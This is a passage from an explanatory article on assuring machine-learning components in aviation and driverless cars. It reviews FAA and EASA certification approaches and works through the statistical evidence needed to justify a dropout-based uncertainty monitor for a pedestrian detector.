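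The standard groups a model and the software that processes its inputs and outputs into a "machine learning constituent". This unit could include an uncertainty threshold that triggers an alarm. Grouping them would help developers test the network and the alarm together, but it would be a poor reason to treat them as independent safeguards. The standard connects the constituent to existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware, which remain unchanged.

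### The FAA's approach

EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out a strategy but no detailed certification rules. It distinguishes between ensuring the safety of AI and using AI to make aviation safer. The FAA plans to start with less critical uses and with models that do not change after deployment.

In one early project, Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot can reject its advice, so the project used level D. Collins described the operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance.

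This is a sensible first case, but a landing camera is much harder to test. The conventional calculation can give a correct answer for almost any combination of inputs, which a camera system cannot do for an unfamiliar runway. Testing a function with three numerical inputs at 100 values each takes a million tests, while even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

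The FAA also expects applicants to set requirements and supply evidence for six characteristics. The last column of the table suggests how an uncertainty method might contribute.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected values in the data | None directly |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its ODD | Flagging inputs from outside |
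| Expected error | A statistical measure of prediction errors | Lowering the error among accepted outputs |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | A calibrated interval or probability |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Comparing predictions on altered copies of an image |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Pointing to possible gaps |

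"Level of confidence" comes closest to an uncertainty requirement, but its definition could mean either showing that 95% of all position estimates are within two metres of the truth or providing a separate interval for every image. Conformal prediction can support the first under its usual conditions. The second is more useful to a pilot in fog, but much harder to validate.

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. This concern is well founded for uncertainty estimates. A team could document and review every step of dropout training and still produce an uncertainty estimate that does not rise where training data is missing, as in the experiments by Djupskås and colleagues. Testing the finished model might reveal the problem, but tests cannot cover every unfamiliar scene, so evidence about how the team collected its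 data is still needed.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report, examines runtime assurance and contingency management, which correspond to monitoring a system and switching to a fallback. It concludes that better ways to manage model uncertainty are needed and recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. The report was published in June 2026, but the research ended in September 2024, so it does not cover EASA's later proposals.

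A second FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026), develops a safety argument for a more demanding use, a level A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. It uses Overarching Properties, an approach that requires showing that the intended behaviour is right, that the system achieves it, and that nothing else in the system could cause unacceptable harm. The report is research and does not approve any aircraft, but it addresses the level of risk that the first release of ED-324 leaves out.

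## How can a developer argue that an uncertainty monitor is good enough?

To rely on an uncertainty monitor, a developer has to connect its test results to the accident it is meant to prevent. The developer can do this with an assurance argument, splitting a safety claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. Suppose the monitor uses Monte Carlo dropout and checks the pedestrian detector of a driverless car that travels at up to 50 km/h in town. The figures for this car are invented, but the calculations apply to any monitor of this kind.

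AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, divides such an argument into six stages, from the component's role in the larger system to its deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows AMLAS to build a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK works only on rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its safety case still needed 34 items, such as requirements, datasets and test logs.

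A complete argument can still be weak, so *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines three sources of doubt: the assumptions about the context, the evidence itself, and the step from the evidence to the claim. The table lists the claims for the dropout monitor and the evidence each one needs.

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | At most 1 encounter in 50,000 leaves a missed pedestrian unhandled | Hazard analysis of the whole car |
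| Required miss rate | The monitor may miss at most 1 in 1,000 detector errors | Calculation from the limit above |
| Operating conditions | The monitor works throughout the operational design domain (ODD) and just outside it | List of conditions, with test data for each |
| Estimator | The dropout spread rises when the detector misses someone | Comparison of methods on missed pedestrians |
| Threshold | One setting catches enough errors with few enough false alarms | Tuning data kept separate from the test data |
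| Test | The miss rate is below the limit with 95% confidence | About 3,000 independent errors, all caught |
| Fallback | The car slows in time after 999 of 1,000 correct alarms | Timing measurements and track tests |
| Service | The earlier claims stay true | Records from cars in use |

### The hazard and the required miss rate

The car might hit a pedestrian the detector has not reported. Braking from 50 km/h at 6 m/s² takes about 16 metres, so suppose the developer treats the detector as wrong if it has not reported the pedestrian by the time the car is 25 metres away. The developer counts encounters (one approach to one pedestrian) rather than frames, because each encounter can lead to at most one accident.

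Suppose the detector is wrong in 1 encounter in 100. If the monitor misses a share m of these errors and the fallback fails after a share f of the correct alarms, the rate of unhandled errors is

0.01 × (m + (1 − m)f)

With m and f both at 0.001, this is about 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000, which just meets the limit.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 is the weakest part of the argument. DIN SPEC 92005, the German specification for uncertainty estimates, has requirements and recommendations under twelve headings, including calibration, overconfidence and statistical confidence. But DIN says it does not set the uncertainty criteria needed for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area. A developer can use it to specify and document an estimator, but has to get the limit from elsewhere.

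In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) warn that deriving a limit for one network from a tolerable collision rate always requires additional assumptions. Here, one assumption is how many unhandled errors end in a collision, since some pedestrians step back before they are hit.

Needless braking is a second hazard. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could often brake in time to avoid a pedestrian the system had missed, but would have no chance to counteract needless braking. The argument therefore also needs a limit on false alarms.

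### Where the monitor has to work

If the detector's ODD is daylight with at most moderate rain, the monitor must also work in dusk and heavy rain, because it should raise an alarm in those conditions. Sicking and colleagues therefore give the uncertainty estimator its own ODD, usually wider than the network's. They suggest describing this ODD both with limits on properties such as lighting and with example scenes inside, outside and on its border. If a scene falls within the limits but an expert would exclude it, the description has a gap.

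No such description covers everything. The scene with the woman and the reflective board, for example, meets every limit on light and weather. Burton and Herd point out that developers may not fully know what counts as a pedestrian, which undermines every later claim about unfamiliar inputs. As one remedy, they suggest simplifying the task so that the car has to detect any obstacle, human or not.

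### The choice of estimator

Sicking and colleagues sort requirements for an estimator into ten categories, including calibration, extra computation and ease of integration. Monte Carlo dropout is easy to integrate and needs little extra memory, but it is slow to run, and switching off units also reduces the network's capacity. In *An Application-Oriented Process Model for Selecting Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Machine Learning*, Holderied, Hörtling and colleagues (2026) supplement the technical criteria with practical obstacles they observed in research projects.

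These criteria help narrow the choice, but the argument depends on whether the spread between passes rises when the detector misses a pedestrian. The monitor can measure the spread among the weak candidates that the detector discards, but there is no spread if every pass treats the pedestrian as background.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch tested monitors on this kind of silent error in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026). They labelled a photograph unsafe if the YOLOv8 detector missed anyone in it. They then trained a monitor to predict the label by comparing the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. With the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted. Three methods that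 look for unfamiliar features raised the figure to only 65.1–65.5%.

A developer can't assume that a general sign of unfamiliarity will indicate missed people, and has to test dropout on missed people directly. Even with the best monitor, the detector missed 15.5% of the people in accepted photographs.

### The alarm threshold

Sicking and colleagues write each measurable requirement as a description of the data, a measure and a pass mark. For this monitor, the data are encounters in the extended ODD, the measure is the share of detector errors it flags in time, and the pass mark is 99.9%.

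To catch 99.9% of errors, the alarm threshold must be low enough to miss only the most confident error in every thousand. If dropout gives even 1% of errors as little spread as ordinary correct outputs, any threshold that meets this requirement will also flag a large share of correct outputs. Errors learned from wrong labels could easily make up that 1%.

The limit on false alarms pushes the threshold the other way. Suppose the car may brake needlessly once per 1,000 kilometres. At an average of 25 km/h and 30 frames per second, it processes 4.3 million frames over that distance. Even a limit of one mild, needless slowdown per kilometre would allow only one false alarm in about 4,300 frames. If no threshold meets both limits, the developer needs a better estimator, a gentler fallback or a smaller claim.

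### How many errors the test needs

If the monitor's true miss rate is p, the probability that it catches all of n independent errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, n has to be large enough that a monitor with exactly that miss rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The test therefore needs about 3,000 detector errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. Because the detector is wrong in 1% of encounters, the developer has to label about 300,000 encounters to find that many errors. Each error the monitor misses raises both numbers.

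| Errors the monitor missed | Detector errors needed | Encounters to label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |

A monitor that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 3,000 errors. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. The developer should choose the size of the test in advance, since adding data until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

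Splitting the claim between detector and monitor does not reduce the amount of data needed. The two rates multiply to 1 in 100,000, and showing directly that unflagged errors are rarer than that also takes about 300,000 encounters. If the detector were ten times better, the monitor could miss 1 error in 100 and the test would need only 300 errors, but finding them would still take 300,000 encounters.

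Developers can find errors faster by seeking out difficult scenes, such as crowded crossings at dusk. They then have to weight the results by how often each kind of scene occurs in use, which may be hard to measure. Errors will also go unrecorded if the people or software labelling the data miss the same half-hidden pedestrians as the detector.

### Frames, encounters and conditions

At 30 frames per second, a camera could record 3,000 frames with errors in 100 seconds. But if the detector misses one pedestrian for a second, the 30 frames show nearly the same image, and the monitor will probably flag all of them or none. For groups of k frames with correlation ρ between their results, n frames are worth roughly

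n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 3,000 frames in groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.9, this is about 111. If the monitor catches every error, the developer can then claim a miss rate below 2.7%, far from the required 0.1%.

SMIRK's verification dataset has far fewer independent examples than images. Its 208,884 images come from 1,888 short scripted scenes, with about 110 images each. All the pedestrians are copies of three computer-generated figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. For a claim about people's appearance, the sample size is closer to three than to 200,000. Borg and colleagues did keep all the frames from each video together when they divided their development data, so that near-copies of training images would not appear in the validation set.

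Even 3,000 independent errors support a claim only about the mixture of conditions they came from. If 0.1% of the 300,000 encounters took place in snow, the data include 300 snow encounters and, at the average error rate, three errors. If the monitor caught all three, the developer could claim, at the same confidence level, only that it misses no more than 63% of errors in snow. Separate claims for ten conditions at the full standard would require 3,000 errors in each, or 30,000 in total.

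Burton and Herd point out that any measured failure rate depends on how often the conditions that trigger failures occur, and nobody knows that frequency exactly in open traffic. More data from the same streets narrows the confidence interval but does not remove this doubt.

### What happens after an alarm

At 25 metres from the pedestrian, the car has 9 metres, or about 0.65 seconds, before it must start braking. Twenty dropout passes of 30 milliseconds each, run one after another, would take 0.6 seconds of that time. Sicking and colleagues recommend measuring the whole distribution of run times because occasional slow runs may not show up in an average. In this example, if one run in 1,000 were too slow, those slow runs alone would use up the fallback's entire allowance for failure.

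The fallback also has to be the safer action. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder that treats a poorly reconstructed image as unfamiliar, much as SelfOracle does. It is meant to prevent needless braking, so the car does not brake when the detector reports a pedestrian in an image the monitor classifies as unfamiliar. On the verification data, the monitor cut false detections within 80 metres from 0.21% to 0.015% of images, below the 0.1% limit. But it also raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%.

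The result still met SMIRK's limit of 7%, so the safety case passed. However, all 2,762 correct detections that the monitor discarded were within 50 metres, and 92% of them were of the construction worker. The monitor was trained on three other figures, so it probably rejected this one because it was unfamiliar. In the car, once the monitor rejects an object, that object stays rejected for the rest of the encounter. Even so, SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 of the main simulated tests and avoided a collision in 23.

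The car slows down when the dropout monitor detects uncertainty, so it would drive more cautiously around an unfamiliar construction worker. But it would also brake needlessly more often. The two designs would need different arguments even if their monitors were equally accurate.

### Repeating a random test

Rueß and Burton point out that traditional safety engineering relies on deterministic behaviour to make systems testable. Monte Carlo dropout, however, is random by design. Suppose the true spread of the outputs for an image is 20% above the alarm threshold, and the outputs roughly follow a bell curve. With 10 passes, the estimated spread falls below the threshold in about 28% of runs, so an engineer who replays a missed alarm may find that the monitor now raises it. With 100 passes, the estimate falls below the threshold in about 1% of runs.

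The randomness does not invalidate the sample-size calculation, provided that the random choices in the car follow the same distribution as those in the test. The measured miss rate is then an average over both images and random choices. However, the randomness makes it harder to investigate individual failures and to check that a software change has fixed them.

Sicking and colleagues suggest making the estimator reproducible by seeding every random number generator, which means starting each one from a known value so that it repeats the same sequence. Using a fixed set of dropout patterns, or masks, also makes the monitor repeatable, but with an unlucky set it will miss the same scene on every frame. In the example with 10 passes, this would happen with about 28% of mask sets. If the masks changed on each frame and the scene did not, the monitor would miss three frames in a row only about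 2% of the time.

A good compromise is to use new masks on every frame but derive each seed from the frame number and record the seed. This keeps the benefit of varied masks, and engineers can reproduce any result exactly if the software and hardware also do the calculations in the same order. Whichever method they choose, developers should repeat the test with several seeds or mask sets. Sicking and colleagues regard a result that depends heavily on such a setting as a reason to doubt the test. Developers who choose the best of 20 mask sets also need fresh test data, just as they would after choosing the best of 20 models.

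The random number generator becomes part of the safety argument too. If a defect made it switch off units 10% of the time instead of 20%, each unit's relative variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.09 and the spread would shrink by about a quarter, so the monitor would miss more errors. Sicking and colleagues include a check for uncertainty values close to zero in their list of basic technical tests. This check would detect a generator that had stopped completely, but finding the smaller defect would require the start-up test on stored images described earlier.

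### Monitoring in service and retraining

The argument can become false after release, for example when electric scooters become common. Burton and Herd include a claim about operation in their structure and expect developers to restrict or withdraw the system if new observations contradict an assumption. Another specification, DIN's *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), deals with performance losses not caused by attacks.

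A fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians a day would have about 100 detector errors a day. At the required miss rate, the monitor would fail to flag one error every ten days. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, it would fail to flag one a day, and the developer could notice the increase within a week or two if someone recorded those errors. But an unflagged error leaves no alarm in the log. Developers can find some of these errors by checking earlier frames when the detector reports a pedestrian late, or by comparing the log with radar, though they will not find a pedestrian whom no sensor ever reported.

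Retraining changes the network's weights and therefore its dropout spread, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable. The developer can run the new network on the old labelled recordings, which avoids most of the labelling, but has to count the errors again. If the new network makes half as many errors, the recordings contain only 1,500 of them, enough to show a miss rate below 1 in 500. If the developer used failures from those recordings to improve the training data, the recordings are no longer an independent test.

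Sicking and colleagues leave open whether an update requires rerunning all the tests. They suggest that small changes in the broad test results might indicate when older, more detailed results still apply, but this would need testing. They also suggest hiding some test cases from the development team, which would make recordings usable for longer.

### Can uncertainty carry a quantified claim?

One position is that an uncertainty monitor can count toward the numerical safety claim, like any other component with a measured failure rate. The test above only counts how often an alarm accompanies an error, so it needs no theory about what the dropout spread means. Burton and Herd think a convincing argument might be possible for a network that nobody can fully interpret if its task is well defined and fairly simple. A shuttle on a fixed route at 15 km/h fits that description better than a car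 in city traffic, because the developer can sample nearly everything the shuttle will encounter.

Some methods also offer guarantees intended to hold when conditions change. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts a system's path and checks whether it is safe, instead of rejecting every unfamiliar input. The monitor uses adaptive conformal prediction, which corrects its error margins as outcomes arrive and makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. This suits path prediction because the vehicle's true path can soon be measured. It is harder to apply to missed pedestrians, because the car may never receive data showing that it missed one.

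The opposing view is that uncertainty estimates can only support safeguards that are sufficient without them. The relation between dropout spread and error was observed in past data and may not hold in the unfamiliar scenes where the developer needs the monitor. Burton and Herd find similar weaknesses throughout the argument for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Developers struggle to define such inputs, rarely encounter them in tests, and often cannot show that these inputs cause the detector's errors. Burton and Herd conclude that current methods cannot produce a convincing argument when the environment, the task and the network are all poorly understood.

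For a pedestrian detector in city traffic, the second position fits the evidence better, at least for a claim as strong as detecting 999 in 1,000 failures. In Grewal and colleagues' simulations, the dropout monitor detected 92% of failures on average, on an empty track and with a favourably chosen threshold. It therefore missed 8%, which is 80 times the 0.1% that such a claim allows.

Testing on about 30,000 labelled encounters could support a smaller claim. If the monitor missed 20 of 300 independent errors in those encounters, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 10 errors under the sampled conditions. Radar and other safeguards would then have to reduce the remaining errors by a factor of 100, and the developer would have to show that these safeguards do not fail in the same scenes as the monitor.

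If the car meets its safety limit without relying on the monitor, the developer no longer has to prove the miss rate at this level. Rueß and Burton propose that developers make a system as certain as reasonably possible, by analogy with the rule that they should reduce risk as far as is reasonable. A monitor could be worth adding for that reason even without a proven detection rate. The developer would still have to show that the monitor's false alarms do not cause accidents and that, unlike SMIRK's monitor, it never cancels a correct detection.
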